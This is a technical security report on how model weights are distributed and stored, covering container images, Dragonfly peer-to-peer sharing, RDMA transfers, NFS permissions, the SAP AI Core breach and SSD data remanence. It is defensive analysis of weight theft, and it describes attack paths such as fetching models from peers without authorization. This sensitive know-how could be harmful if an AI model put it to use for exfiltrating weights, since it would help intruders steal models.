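When the weights and the serving program share an image, every person or tool that needs the program can read the weights. That may include developers tracing a fault and tools that scan images for security flaws. Every update to the program also creates a new version of the whole image. Newer methods keep the weights separate from the program.

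One method keeps the registry but replaces the image with a model artifact. Docker's version has a manifest, a configuration file and layers, like an image, but each layer is a single uncompressed file. Compression hardly shrinks weights, and the serving program can read an uncompressed file straight from the drive. Because the layer leaves out file names and modification times, the same weights always produce the same digest, so the registry stores them once. An ordinary image layer includes these details, so rebuilding an image with identical weights can add another full copy to the registry.

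A single-file layer also avoids the deleted-file problem, because there are no earlier layers with hidden contents. The manifest lists every file in the artifact. The small configuration file discloses the model's size, parameter count and precision to anyone who can read it, even without downloading the weights. ModelPack, a specification hosted by the CNCF, also packages models as OCI artifacts without tying them to one company's tools. Docker plans to make its own format work better with ModelPack.

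KAITO, an open-source tool for running models on Kubernetes, starts a helper container that downloads the weights as an artifact before the model server begins. KAITO's *Model As OCI Artifacts* reports that separating the weights from the container image cut the build time for Falcon-40B, a 40-billion-parameter model, from nearly two hours to minutes. It also reports that containerd has only limited support for artifacts, which may be why KAITO uses its own download step.

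Other methods put the model in its own container image, as in the sidecar and image-volume methods that Kliukovkin timed. Red Hat's *About OCI-compliant model containers* calls such model containers "modelcars". In KServe's version of the sidecar, the containers in the pod can see each other's processes, which lets the server reach the model's files. Another container in the same pod, such as a log collector, may be able to reach them too. With an image volume, only the containers that the engineer names can see the model's folder.

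A company can also keep the weights out of the registry and have each pod download them from a bucket, as in AWS's *Decoupling model artifacts from container image*.

| Method | Do the weights have their own permissions and versions? | Where the node keeps them | What removes them from the node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in the server's image | No | Image store | The kubelet's cleanup |
| Sidecar | Yes | Image store | The kubelet's cleanup |
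| Image volume | Yes | Image store | The kubelet's cleanup |
| Model artifact with KAITO, on nodes with fast drives | Yes | A storage volume on the node's drive | Deleting the volume |
| Bucket download, as AWS describes it | Yes | A temporary folder | Removing the pod |

Sidecars and image volumes let a company control separately who may download the weights, but the copy still ends up in the same image store. An old model can stay there until disk usage reaches the same 85% threshold, and the same credential check controls which other pods can use it. Kubernetes also tends to place pods on nodes that already have their images, and now takes image volumes into account, according to the newsletter Last Week in Kubernetes Development. This speeds up starts and may keep the weights on fewer nodes.

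KAITO's and AWS's methods keep the weights out of the image store, so neither KEP-2535 nor the kubelet's image cleanup covers them. In AWS's example, the copy is deleted with the pod. AWS concedes that a company must itself manage retention in the bucket and loses the benefit of an image that stays on the node.

Downloading from a bucket also changes who holds the credential. When the kubelet downloads an image, the model server does not need a registry password. In AWS's set-up, the pod's service account has permission to read the bucket, so an intruder who takes over the model server may be able to use it to download other models. AWS tells companies to limit the permission to the relevant part of the bucket. If that part contains only the model the pod already serves, the intruder gains little from the permission.

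AWS's last option is to build the weights into the machine image, the template from which a company starts new servers. Each server then starts with the model already on its drive and doesn't need to download it. The template is another plaintext copy of the weights, and anyone who can start a server from it and log in can read them without contacting a registry.

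## Can any machine in the fleet fetch the model from its peers?

In peer-to-peer distribution, serving nodes pass the model to one another, so most of them don't download it from the registry. A registry checks a credential before it sends a file, but Dragonfly, a widely used peer-to-peer system, does not repeat that check between nodes. A machine that can reach the other nodes may therefore be able to get a model that it isn't authorized to download from the registry.

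### How Dragonfly spreads a file

Dragonfly is an open-source system that began as a way to distribute container images at the scale of Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, and now also handles model files. By January 2026 it had reached graduated status, the highest level of project maturity at the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), according to The New Stack's *CNCF Dragonfly speeds container model sharing with P2P* (2026).

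As Qi, in *Dragonfly Security Self-Assessment*, describes it, the system has four parts. A peer is a program on each node that downloads and shares files. A seed peer is the first to fetch a file from its original source. The scheduler decides which peer sends to which, and the manager stores settings and lets administrators load files in advance. A download goes as follows:

1. A program on a node asks for a file. The node's peer receives the request and registers it with the scheduler.
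2. If no peer has the file yet, the scheduler has a seed peer fetch it from the source, such as a registry or a bucket.
3. The seed peer splits the file into pieces and passes each one on as soon as it arrives, without waiting for the rest.
4. The node reports each finished piece to the scheduler, which can then send other nodes there for it. A node therefore uploads while it is still downloading.
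5. The node checks each piece against its hash and joins the pieces together.

In 2026, CNCF published a worked example by Pavan Madduri, an engineer at the supplier W.W. Grainger who contributes to Dragonfly. In the example, each of the 200 GPU nodes in a cluster needs a 130 GB model. If every node downloads it separately, the source sends 26 TB. With Dragonfly, the source sends about 130 GB to the seed peer, or 99.5% less. The nodes still receive 26 TB in total, but nearly all of it comes from other machines in the cluster.

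Peer sharing also keeps most of the copies out of the source's log. A registry that sends 200 full copies itself can show in its log which machine took each one. If the machines share the model through Dragonfly instead, the registry sends only one copy, and any record of who received the others has to come from Dragonfly's logs.

### What a peer checks before it sends a piece

Qi, who leads Dragonfly's security work, lists permission checks among the things the project does not try to do, writing that "Dragonfly does not provide download access control". Companies that want such control have to apply it at the source, but the source is not involved when peers later pass the file to each other.

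Dragonfly's digest check confirms that a layer arrived intact, even from a peer the node does not trust, but not that the node was entitled to request it. Nobody could guess a digest, but digests are not secret, because manifests and many build logs list them. A company also cannot withdraw a digest from one reader, as it can a password, because the digest changes only when the file does.

Dragonfly's *Dfdaemon* gives a sample configuration for version 2.5.0 in which an image layer's identifier is derived from the layer's digest alone. The same layer therefore has the same identifier in two different registries, so nodes need not download or store it twice. The identifier does not include which registry allowed the download, or for whom.

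Suppose one team's nodes may download a private model and another team's may not. A node on the second team would normally request the manifest from the registry first, and the registry would refuse. The sample configuration sends only layer requests through the peers, so this refusal still stops ordinary software. It does not stop someone who already knows the layers' digests and can reach a peer that holds them. According to Dragonfly's *Threat Model*, written for version 2.2.0, an attacker with access to a peer's control interface can download files from that peer.

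Other peer-to-peer systems have the same problem. Spegel lets each node serve the image layers in its own containerd store to the rest of the cluster. Uber's Kraken runs an agent on each machine and uses a central tracker to connect agents that hold pieces of a file. In both, a node can get a layer from another node without going through the original registry. Even if the registry refuses to serve a node, that node may still get the layer from a peer unless the system adds its own check.

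Administrators can make Dragonfly stricter than its sample configuration, which has these settings:

- **Sharing is on.** Each peer offers what it has downloaded to the others.
- **Certificates are off.** The file has optional certificate settings for the control traffic between components. It has none for the separate ports that carry the pieces.
- **Pieces travel over TCP.** TCP does not encrypt data by itself. The alternative, QUIC, always encrypts, but encryption does not establish that the receiver may have the file.
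- **Cached files stay for 720 hours after their last use.** They also survive a restart of the peer program, so a popular model can stay in the cache indefinitely.

Dragonfly's cache is separate from the container runtime's image store, so a node that downloads an image through Dragonfly can hold the same weights in both. Removing the image may leave the cached pieces on the node.

A Dragonfly certificate shows that a machine belongs to the installation, but not which models it may read. In the setup described in Dragonfly's security guide, the components load their certificates from a Kubernetes Secret, and a peer and the scheduler check each other before they exchange messages. This keeps out machines that have no certificate.

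It is also unclear whether the encryption covers the pieces of the model as well as the control messages. Qi writes that peers encrypt data in transit when administrators turn on the security feature. Since then, a new transfer protocol, Vortex, has replaced the older method of moving pieces. CNCF's *Dragonfly v2.4.0 is released* (2026) reports that Vortex cuts download time for large files by 50% over TCP and 40% over QUIC. But Dragonfly's *Vortex Protocol* lists encryption as a possible future extension. A company that relies on encryption between peers should test whether it covers the pieces.

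A draft of Dragonfly's *Roadmap v2.5* included tokens to authenticate control requests, but the sample configuration for 2.5.0 has no setting for them.

### The 2023 audit and what followed

In July 2023, two consultants from the security company Trail of Bits spent four engineer-weeks reviewing Dragonfly's code. Their report, *DragonFly2 Security Assessment* (Płatek and Alws, 2023), lists 19 findings, five of high severity. The consultants rated the access controls weak and could not work out which parts of the system were meant to trust which. They asked the developers whether one peer should be able to reach files anywhere on another peer's machine.

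Płatek and Alws checked the fixes a month later. The developers had resolved 11 findings, partly resolved five and left three open. Of the five high-severity findings, they had resolved one, partly resolved two and left two open. The audit probably missed some flaws, since Płatek and Alws looked only briefly at the manager's login system and did not review cryptography or configuration. Dragonfly (2023) acknowledged that the project was too large to review in full in the time available.

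Formal advisories for several findings came out only in September 2025. GitLab's *CVE-2025-59352* (2025) covers access to other peers' files, CIRCL's *GHSA-255v-qv84-29p5* covers certificates, and INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59345* (2025) covers the manager's job interface, which controls tasks such as preloading files. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24124* (2026) followed in January 2026 and GitLab's *CVE-2026-54637* (2026) in July.

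| Flaw | Cause | Reach | Version listed as fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to other peers' files | Peers accepted requests for files anywhere on their machine | Reading secret data, writing files and running code on another peer's machine | 2.1.0 |
| Certificates for any address | The manager did not check that a requested address belonged to the peer requesting it | Posing as another machine, which defeats the mutual certificate check | 2.1.0 |
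| Open job interface | The manager required no login for it | Creating, changing and deleting jobs, enough of them to stop the manager from working | 2.1.0, then 2.4.1-rc.1 |
| Scheduler connects to internal addresses | The scheduler used an address supplied by the caller without checking it | Services on the internal network, whose responses could then go to other peers | 2.4.4-rc.3 |

The first flaw had the widest reach, because an intruder on one peer could read files that had never passed through Dragonfly, including keys and model weights from elsewhere on the machine. SUSE's *CVE-2025-59352* rates the flaw critical, with a base score of 9.8 out of 10. The second flaw undermined the main defence against such an intruder, because a peer could obtain a valid certificate in another machine's name.

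The records conflict on when the job interface flaw was fixed. In September 2025 it was listed as fixed in 2.1.0, but the January 2026 advisory covers every version up to 2.4.1-rc.0. The 2023 fix review suggests this is because the developers added new job endpoints that required a token but left the old ones open. CNCF's *Dragonfly v2.5.0 is released* (2026) reports that the June release removed the old endpoints for preloading files. The release also stopped Dragonfly from passing on login headers when a server redirects a download to a different site. A company still running 2.1.0 because the 2025 advisories list it as safe should upgrade.

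The July 2026 flaw has a medium severity score of 5.3, calculated with no loss of confidentiality, although the same advisory describes a way to read internal data. By default, the scheduler neither encrypts its connections nor checks who is calling, according to the original advisory, which is reprinted in Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-56058*.

Płatek and Alws also found a weakness in Dragonfly's integrity checks, which computed a file's SHA-256 hash from the MD5 hashes of its pieces. Attackers can construct two different pieces with the same MD5 hash, so a malicious peer could have swapped one for the other without changing the file's SHA-256 hash. This was one of the two high-severity findings still open after the fix review. Qi's later self-assessment lists BLAKE3, a modern hash function, for checking pieces.

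A second review, CNCF TAG Security's *Dragonfly TAG-Security Security Assessment* (2025), examines the design instead of individual bugs. It praises the architecture for efficiency but calls the system "brittle" because a compromise of one component is not well contained. For example, only the encrypted connection protects the hashes that tell a peer which content to fetch, so if a peer ends up with a wrong hash, nobody can trace where it came from. The assessment recommends that the manager sign these hashes and that the project have another audit.

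### Copying weights from one GPU to another

Some companies skip files and copy the weights between the memories of GPUs on different machines. They use remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which a network card reads another machine's memory without involving that machine's processor or operating system. LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* explains that this removes several intermediate copies and delays. RDMA also prevents software from checking each read. The owner of the memory registers a region with its network card and shares a key for it. The other machine can then read the region without further approval, so any permission check has to happen before the owner shares the key.

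Runway, which makes video-generation models, copies model weights to new GPUs from GPUs that have already loaded them. According to *60x Faster Cold Starts* (Farias and Sammons, 2026), it does this because a worker gets 2 to 10 gigabits per second from cloud storage but 200 to 400 over the links between GPU nodes. The company deploys new code dozens of times a day, often without changing the weights. Copying between GPUs saves 347 TB of transfers daily.

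A new worker looks in a shared Redis database for a peer with the same model version. Before the copy starts, each side writes a random number to the database and the other adds one to it. Farias and Sammons designed this exchange to confirm that both sides are running and ready, because the transfer software can hang forever if one of them has crashed. The exchange does not verify identity, so any program that can write to the database could take part. Protection therefore depends on who can reach the database and the GPU network.

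Runway's integrity check has a similar purpose. The receiver hashes 100 sampled values from each parameter tensor (a block of weights) and compares the result with hashes that the first worker stored in the same database. This catches a faulty transfer quickly. An attacker could evade the check by changing only unsampled values, since the sample is the same every time, or by replacing the stored hashes.

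Runway's workers still need the storage credential even though they can take weights from a peer, because a worker downloads the model from storage if no peer responds in time. The GPU route therefore adds a way to read the weights without removing any, but it avoids leaving a new copy on the receiving node's drive.

Reinforcement learning uses the same kind of transfer to update inference servers during training. The servers generate answers, training GPUs adjust the weights based on how good the answers were, and the servers need the new weights before they continue. Usually, a few training GPUs broadcast the full weights to all the inference GPUs, and each inference GPU keeps only the share it needs.

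LMSYS replaced the broadcast in SGLang, an open-source inference engine, with direct transfers from every training GPU. Updating a trillion-parameter version of Kimi K2 took 7.2 seconds instead of 53. Small models gained little or nothing, and one with 30 billion parameters took longer than before. The method also leaves more of the model in memory, because each training process keeps a 32 GB staging copy of one inference GPU's share in host memory. The 256 processes in the Kimi K2 test held about 8 TB of staging copies, as much as eight complete models.

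In *Large-Scale Sharded Weight Transfer with Ray Direct Transport (RDT) in vLLM*, Hao, Hegde and colleagues report a similar speed with a larger load in vLLM, another open-source engine. They updated four replicas of Kimi K2 at 16 bits per parameter, 7.9 TB in all, in 7.53 seconds on 48 nodes. Each inference worker identifies the slices of the weights it needs and pulls them from the training GPUs that hold them.

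Sending only slices could improve security as well as speed. A broadcast briefly gives each inference GPU the whole model, whereas a node with eight of a replica's 32 GPUs receives only about a quarter of the model when it pulls slices. But the workers choose what to pull, and Hao and colleagues don't describe trainers checking whether a worker is entitled to a slice. Unless the company adds such a check, an intruder who controls a worker might be able to request the remaining slices too.

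### What NVIDIA assumes about the network

Dynamo is NVIDIA's platform for running inference across many GPUs. NVIDIA's *Secure Deployment Guidelines* base Dynamo's security on two assumptions. The first is that the company deploying Dynamo secures its internal services and keeps them on a trusted network that outside clients cannot reach. The second is that outside clients reach only the part that accepts requests, through a gateway that checks who they are.

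The trusted side includes ModelExpress, NVIDIA's service for caching and moving model weights, and NIXL, the library that copies data between machines over RDMA. Dynamo can encrypt the traffic that carries requests and require certificates at both ends, but NVIDIA warns that certificates replace neither network isolation nor authorisation. Its only advice for the RDMA network is to keep it on the trusted side.

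Dynamo does not create that boundary. The program that installs it on Kubernetes includes no NetworkPolicy, the Kubernetes rule that limits which pods may connect to each other, and without one a cluster normally lets every pod contact every other. The same program makes a control interface on each worker available across the cluster, with no check on who calls it. NVIDIA says of this interface that "Network reachability is not authorization". The company running Dynamo has to write and test the rules that restrict access.

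### One compromised node

There are reasonable arguments for relying on a closed network instead of having peers check permissions. The network stops outsiders before they reach any peer. Skipping the checks avoids delaying transfers designed to take seconds, and it removes the need for a permission service that could fail while hundreds of nodes are starting. Peer checks also can't stop an intruder on a node that serves a model from copying that model, because the node has to hold it in readable form.

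The last argument settles the question only if every node serves the same model. Suppose a fleet has 500 nodes and ten models of 1 TB each, with every model on 50 nodes. Each node's registry credential opens only the model it serves. An intruder takes full control of one node, either a serving node or a monitoring machine in the same cluster that runs the peer program but serves no model.

| What protects transfers between peers (illustration) | Models open to an intruder on a serving node | Models open to an intruder on the monitoring machine |
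|---|---|---|
| A closed network around the whole cluster | 10 | 10 |
| The same, with a certificate for every member | 10 | 10 |
| A separate closed network for each model | 1 | 0 |
| A permission check for each file | 1 | 0 |

The illustration assumes that the intruder can identify the other models' files and that the peer software has no other flaws. A closed network doesn't stop the intruder, who is already inside it. Membership certificates don't either, because a compromised node has a genuine one. Certificates do keep out a machine that has only gained a connection to the network, as long as the company controls how new nodes get them.

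Dividing the network by model protects the other nine models just as well as a check on each file does, and it needs no change to the peer software. It suits a company that gives each model its own nodes for months at a time. It works less well for providers that swap models between GPUs on demand, because the network rules must change with every swap, and a node that keeps its old access can still fetch the model it used to serve.

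Peers could instead check permission for each model file. The service that approves a node's download could issue a short-lived signed permit naming the node and the file's digest, and a peer would verify the permit before sending anything. For RDMA, the peer would verify it before sharing the memory key. KEP-2535 applies the same principle within one machine, where a pod can't use an image just because it is already on the node. If the permit service goes down, new nodes cannot start, which is a drawback similar to that of Kubernetes' "Always" pull policy. A company that encrypts the files before distributing them could let peers share pieces freely and check permission when it hands out the decryption key.

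For a fleet with one model, a well-tested closed network and up-to-date peer software are probably enough, because the intruder already has most of what a permit would protect. With several models, or with other workloads in the same cluster, the company needs either separate networks or permits, though neither restricts the people who administer the whole fleet.

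## Who can read a model that sits on a shared filesystem?

With a shared filesystem, all the serving nodes open the same model files on networked storage instead of passing copies to one another. A company with 500 serving nodes then needs only one stored copy of each model. But any machine connected to that storage may be able to read the model, and in a common set-up the storage server can't verify which user is making a request.

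### One copy for the whole cluster

Shared storage suits AI companies because it lets machines use a model without downloading it first. An evaluation job can open a checkpoint moments after a training job on another machine saves it, and a new serving node with an empty drive can start loading the model immediately.

The oldest system still in wide use is NFS (Network File System), in which a server makes a folder available to other machines. A single server becomes a bottleneck when hundreds of nodes start at the same time, so large clusters often use parallel filesystems such as Lustre and IBM Storage Scale, which split each file across many servers. WEKA and VAST Data sell storage systems designed for AI clusters. Cloud providers rent out managed filesystems, such as Amazon's Elastic File System (EFS).

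An administrator usually mounts the filesystem on a machine once, when the machine starts. The filesystem's folders then appear alongside the machine's own, and any program can open whatever its user account has permission to read. Programs share the machine's connection, so they don't each have to present a credential, as they would to download from a bucket. Serving nodes usually start from one template, so a single line in it can mount the storage on every node in the fleet.

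### Who decides whether a read is allowed

On a classic NFS share, the client machine largely determines who can read a model. According to *exports(5)*, the manual page for the Linux NFS server's settings, the server grants or refuses access based on the user and group numbers in each request. The client supplies those numbers, and the default security mode doesn't verify them cryptographically. Red Hat's *File permissions on exported file systems* warns that file permissions are the only protection once a machine has mounted the share. Two people with the same user number on different machines can change each other's files.

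By default, the server accepts these requests only from low-numbered network ports, which on Linux normally only root, the administrator account, can use. An ordinary user therefore can't write a program that sends someone else's number. This protection fails if an untrusted person becomes root on any machine that can mount the share, which can happen through a software flaw. IBM's *Vulnerability in Linux kernel crypto subsystem could allow local privilege escalation* describes one that let a local user with few privileges become root.

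The server's export list names the machines that may mount each folder, by host name, network range or wildcard. A network range is convenient when nodes come and go, but it also admits any other machine that later gets an address in the range. Administrators can require each machine to present a certificate, which is stronger evidence of identity than an address. By default, the server also accepts machines without a certificate. The certificate identifies the machine, not the user.

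If an administrator exports only one folder of a filesystem, a malicious client may be able to reach files elsewhere on that filesystem by guessing their internal identifiers. The server can check that each requested file lies inside the exported folder, but this check has been off by default since version 1.1.0 of the Linux NFS tools because it causes problems when files are renamed. The manual advises exporting only whole filesystems, so a company that wants a separate export for each model should put each model on its own filesystem.

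Kerberos replaces the claimed number with a ticket, which a central server issues to each user or program and the NFS server verifies cryptographically. The strictest of the three Kerberos modes also encrypts the traffic. A model server has to start without anyone typing a password, so its node normally keeps a key file for it, which the node's administrators can read. But they can only pose as identities whose keys or tickets are on their machine, so the administrator of a research machine can't pose as a serving account that has never used that machine.

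Commercial and parallel filesystems can also divide their storage into tenants, each with its own folders, users and permitted machines. The storage system then controls access, rather than the client. Lustre can restrict a group of machines to one folder and translate the user IDs they send, so sending a false ID doesn't give access to files outside that group's own.

In Kubernetes, a pod normally gets storage through a claim, which only pods in the same namespace (a named division of the cluster) can use. The node mounts the storage, so requests reach the storage server from the node's address whichever pod is reading. Unless a cluster policy forbids it, whoever writes the pod's settings can choose the user and group numbers it runs under, which classic NFS relies on to control access. The settings can also name an NFS server and folder directly, without a claim, although the strictest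 of Kubernetes' built-in pod policies blocks this. A claim's access modes, such as "ReadOnlyMany", mainly describe how many nodes may mount the storage and don't limit who can read it.

Permission to create volumes for the whole cluster needs particular care, because anyone who has it can point a volume at any folder the server exports to the nodes. *CVE-2026-3864* (Zhang, 2026) reports a flaw in the Kubernetes driver for NFS that also let these users delete or change folders outside the one the driver managed.

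### Why root squash doesn't stop administrators

On an ordinary Linux machine, root (user number 0) can read every file. If an NFS server treated user 0 on every client as root, the administrator of any client could read everything on the share. By default, the server therefore replaces user number 0 with the number of an account that owns nothing, usually 65534. This is called root squash.

Root squash applies only to root's user ID. An administrator who is refused as root can switch to the account that runs the model server, and the NFS server then receives that account's ID and sends the file. Root squash also doesn't protect copies already in the node's memory. It mostly prevents accidents, such as a maintenance script running as root and deleting shared files.

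A stricter option, "all squash", maps every user on the client to the same unprivileged user ID. That ID must be able to read the model, so anyone on a machine in the export list can read it, and the list becomes the only access control. This can be a sensible choice for a fleet where each node runs a single program.

In some versions of the Linux NFS software, file permissions and squash settings did not fully restrict what a client could read. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-12801* describes a flaw in the program that handles mount requests. The flaw let a client using NFS version 3 read any folder below an exported one, regardless of either. Red Hat released a fix for Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10 in March 2026.

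### Counting the readers of one folder

Suppose a company keeps ten models on one NFS filesystem and serves each from 50 of its 500 nodes. Research, evaluation and serving jobs all need the files, so an administrator creates a group called "models", lets its members read every model folder and mounts the filesystem on every machine. On the research machines, only their administrators have root. The table shows how many accounts can copy a given model before and after the company gives each model its own filesystem, export list and read-only service account.

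| Who or what can copy the model (illustration) | One export, shared group | Own export, own read-only account |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 40 | 0 |
| Evaluation jobs' accounts | 5 | 0 |
| Serving accounts, one per model | 10 | 1 |
| Conversion job that writes the files | 1 | 1 |
| Administrators of research and evaluation machines | 5 | 0 |
| Administrators of the serving fleet | 10 | 10 |
| Storage administrators | 3 | 3 |
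| **Total accounts** | **74** | **15** |
| **Machines that can mount the model** | **601** | **51** |

The 601 machines are the 500 serving nodes, 60 research machines, 40 evaluation machines and the machine that runs the conversion job. In the first arrangement, each of them can open all ten models.

Most of the reduction comes from the export list. If the company only replaced the shared group with one account per model, 20 accounts could copy the model, but all 601 machines could still mount it, and an intruder with root on any of them could claim the new account's user ID. If the company only split the exports and kept the shared group, the count would fall to 15 accounts and 51 machines, as long as researchers can't log in to serving nodes. Adding the separate account would then protect the model from other programs on the same node. Kerberos with one account per model would give the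 same numbers with a single export, because only 51 machines would hold a key that opens the model.

Making the account read-only prevents an intruder from replacing the model, but not from copying it.

The number of people who can copy the model falls from 58 to 13. That is below the SL3 limit on copying, though the fleet would still break RAND's rule on direct reading. The recount assumes that research and evaluation can do without the files. Evaluation jobs can often send requests to the running model instead. Researchers who study a model's internals usually need the weights, and if the company puts a second copy on a research share for them, the 40 researchers can read the model again.

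### What Wiz found at SAP in 2024

SAP AI Core lets companies train and run models in SAP's cloud. In early 2024, researchers from the security company Wiz signed up as an ordinary customer and ran their own code in a pod, as the service allows. Wiz's *SAPwned* describes how they reached other customers' files.

A filter in the pod was meant to block the pod's traffic to SAP's internal network, but it exempted its own traffic. SAP had stopped pods from running as root but let them use any other user ID, including the filter's. The researchers used this gap to reach the internal network, where they found six EFS filesystems that anyone with a connection could read and change without a credential. Folders named by customer ID held code and training data. Wiz blames the default configuration of EFS for the open access.

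Root squash would not have helped because the pod never ran as root. A credential check at the storage service would have stopped the reads even after the network filter failed. EFS can require an AWS identity from each client and restrict an access point to one folder and one user ID, regardless of the ID the client sends.

The files Wiz describes on those shares were code and datasets, not weights. Separately, a deployment tool on the same network required no login, and the researchers used it to gain administrator rights over the whole Kubernetes cluster. An attacker with those rights could have opened other customers' pods and taken their models, data and cloud passwords.

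Wiz reported the flaws on 25 January 2024. SAP fixed the first in February, but Wiz got around the fix within two weeks using two new flaws. SAP had fixed all the flaws by 15 May, and Wiz published the findings on 17 July. According to Wiz, no customer data was compromised.

### Tenant isolation in storage products since then

SAP's shares had no tenant check, and several storage products that do have one have since been found to apply theirs wrongly. The table draws on INCIBE's *CVE-2026-72921* (2026) for SeaweedFS, an open-source storage system, and on OpenStack's *OSSN-0108* for Ceph, a widely used open-source system that includes a shared filesystem, CephFS. It also draws on The Hacker News' *Dell CSM Flaws Enable Unauthenticated Admin Access and Root on Kubernetes Nodes* (2026) for Dell's Container Storage Modules, which connect Kubernetes to Dell storage, and on stack.watch's *IBM Storage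 Scale* for the IBM entry.

| System | Cause | Reach | Versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeaweedFS | The check compared only the start of a folder's name, so a token for "tenant1" also opened "tenant1234" | Reading and changing other tenants' files | Fixed in 4.24 |
| Ceph | Weak cryptography let the holder of one credential alter its permissions unnoticed | Forging credentials for privileged services | Fixed in 19.2.6 and 20.2.4, with new keys |
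| Dell Container Storage Modules | Parts of the authorisation service required no login, and others relied on keys built into the software | Administrator credentials for every registered storage system, and storage belonging to all tenants | Fixed in 1.18.0 |
| IBM Storage Scale | A faulty permission check on filesets, the sections into which it divides storage | Other users' filesets, for anyone logged in | Affects 5.2.3.0 to 5.2.3.9 and 6.0.1.0 |

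These records describe what an attacker could have done, but they are not evidence that anyone took a model this way. Two of the Dell flaws have the maximum severity score of 10, while the IBM flaw has a medium score of 5.4.

Whether tenants can exploit the Ceph flaws depends on how they connect. In OpenStack, open-source software for running a private cloud, tenants who mount CephFS directly could exploit the flaws because they have a Ceph key on their virtual machines, while tenants who go through an NFS gateway never receive a key. Companies whose tenants mount CephFS directly must upgrade and also issue a new key for every share a tenant uses, because an old key stays valid for any share they miss.

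One of the Ceph flaws also undermined encryption at rest. According to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-50152* (2026), a user with only basic read permission on the cluster's monitoring service could obtain the passphrases that unlock the cluster's encrypted disks and, on some clusters, the key for logging in to every storage host. Two earlier flaws affected file access directly. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-40362* reports that Ceph could apply permissions granted on one filesystem to another, and Red Hat's *CVE-2025-52555* reports that an ordinary user could open folders that belonged to root.

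NVIDIA's AIStore, storage software for large AI datasets, has had authentication flaws disclosed in both 2025 and 2026. Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA AIStore AuthN Hard-coded Credentials Authentication Bypass Vulnerability* (2025) gives a severity score of 9.8 to a flaw caused by credentials written into the program's code. According to Security NEXT's *AI向けストレージ基盤「NVIDIA AIStore」に複数の脆弱性* (2026), NVIDIA disclosed in November 2026 that outsiders could reach the management functions of AIStore's storage nodes without logging in, which could leak data.

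### One copy to watch, or one door to every model

The best argument for shared storage is that it leaves fewer copies to manage. If a company stops using a model, it deletes one folder instead of cleaning up 500 image stores. It can withdraw a machine's access by changing the export list. Nodes can read the model over the network without keeping a copy on their own drives, although some storage clients cache files there.

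In the fleet of 1,511 copies described earlier, loading from shared storage would remove the 500 copies on node drives. It usually wouldn't remove those in page caches and GPU memory, so 1,011 copies would remain.

Central logging also has limited use in detecting theft. The Linux NFS server doesn't record individual file reads by default. Commercial systems can, but with classic NFS the log shows only the user number the client sent. Every serving node reads the entire model when it starts, so a theft from one can look like a restart. Logs help most with machines that have no reason to read the whole model, but a company can keep those machines off the share by removing them from its export lists.

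With shared storage, one mistake can expose every model at once. In the first arrangement above, an intruder with root on any of 601 machines could copy all ten models, which is as bad as the open peer-to-peer network in the previous section. With separate exports, an intruder on a serving node could copy only the model that node already serves. Shared storage with separate exports is therefore a reasonable choice for serving, as long as the company keeps the storage software patched and doesn't let its research machines mount the same share.

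## What is left on a server's drive when the server is reused?

Loading a model from shared storage can keep it off the serving nodes' own drives, but many companies accept a copy on every node because the next start is much faster. Those copies can still be on the drive when the company moves the node to other work, a cloud provider rents the server to someone else, or a technician returns a failed drive to the manufacturer. Data remanence is data that someone can still recover after its owner has deleted it or handed the machine on.

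### What a node keeps, and for how long

GPU servers come with far more local storage than one model needs. Google Cloud attaches 32 drives of 375 GiB to its eight-GPU A4 machine, about 12.9 TB, and lists caching among their intended uses. Nebius, a company that rents out GPUs, puts 23 TB in the eight-GPU servers where it offers local drives. Servers like these have room for a dozen or more 1 TB models, so an operator can load a new model without deleting the old one.

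A copy in a pod's temporary folder disappears with the pod, but caches outside the container remain. The node's image store and Dragonfly's peer cache follow their own cleanup rules, which can leave a retired model in place for weeks or months. Engineers also let containers write to an ordinary folder on the node so that several pods can share one download. Kubernetes doesn't clean this folder, so unless someone writes a job to delete old models, the copies stay until the drive fills up or the company gives up the machine. Until then, any pod that the cluster's rules allow to mount the folder can read them.

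### Why an overwrite can miss the old data

Deleting a file usually removes only the entry that points to the data, and the data stays on the drive until it is overwritten. On a hard disk, the owner can overwrite the file before deleting it. Overwriting is much less dependable on NVMe drives because they store data in flash memory.

*Reliably Erasing Data From Flash-Based Solid State Drives* (Wei, Grupp and colleagues, 2011) explains why old data stays on a flash drive after a program changes it. A flash chip is divided into blocks, each holding many pages, typically 64 to 256 in drives at that time. The drive writes one page at a time, but writing can only turn 1s into 0s. To get the 1s back, it has to erase the whole block. So when a program changes some data, the drive's controller writes the new version to an empty page and updates an internal map. The old page keeps its contents until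 the controller erases its block. Programs on the server can reach only the pages in the map, so they can't read or overwrite the old page.

Drives also contain more flash than they advertise, and the controller uses the extra as working space. The surplus was 6 to 25% in the drives that Wei and colleagues tested. The same share of a 3.84 TB drive would be 230 to 960 GB, enough to hold a large model that overwriting the drive can't erase. The researchers also wrote 1,000 small files to one drive and found up to 16 old copies of some of them. A weight file that the node writes once and then only reads should leave fewer old copies.

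Recovering this data requires physical access to the chips. The researchers built a reader for $1,000 and thought a simpler one would cost as little as $200. A current drive would probably take more work to read, because its chips are denser and its controller scrambles data before writing it. A well-funded attacker could likely undo the scrambling, since it is not encryption.

The operating system can also send the drive a discard command, known as TRIM on older drives, which marks a range of addresses as no longer in use. Many drives then return zeros for those addresses, so the next program can't read the old data there. But the data can stay in the flash until the controller erases it on its own schedule, and Wei and colleagues warn that TRIM has no reliable effect on data security.

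### What the experiments found

Wei and colleagues wrote recognisable patterns to the drives, tried to erase them, took the drives apart and read the chips directly.

| Method | Result in the 2011 tests |
|---|---|
| Deleting a file | 4.3 to 91.3% of the file was still on the solid-state drives |
| Overwriting one file | Up to 75.7% remained, and none of the published procedures worked every time |
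| Overwriting the free space 100 times | 79 to 87% of the deleted files remained |
| Overwriting the whole drive | Two passes were usually enough, but one drive kept about 1% of its data after twenty |
| The drive's own erase command | Worked reliably on four of the seven drives where the researchers could check |
| Deleting the drive's encryption key | Took less than a second, but the researchers could not check the result |

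The drive's own erase command should be the best way to clear it, because the manufacturer knows where all the flash is. *SECURE ERASE in NAND-Based Solid State Drives (SSDs)* (Tanguy, Micron, 2011) describes a version that makes every flash chip erase its blocks. When researchers tested drives' erase commands, the failures they found were software bugs. On two drives the command erased almost nothing unless the drive had recently restarted, though both correctly reported the failure. A third drive reported success with all its data intact, and the researchers could still open its filesystem.

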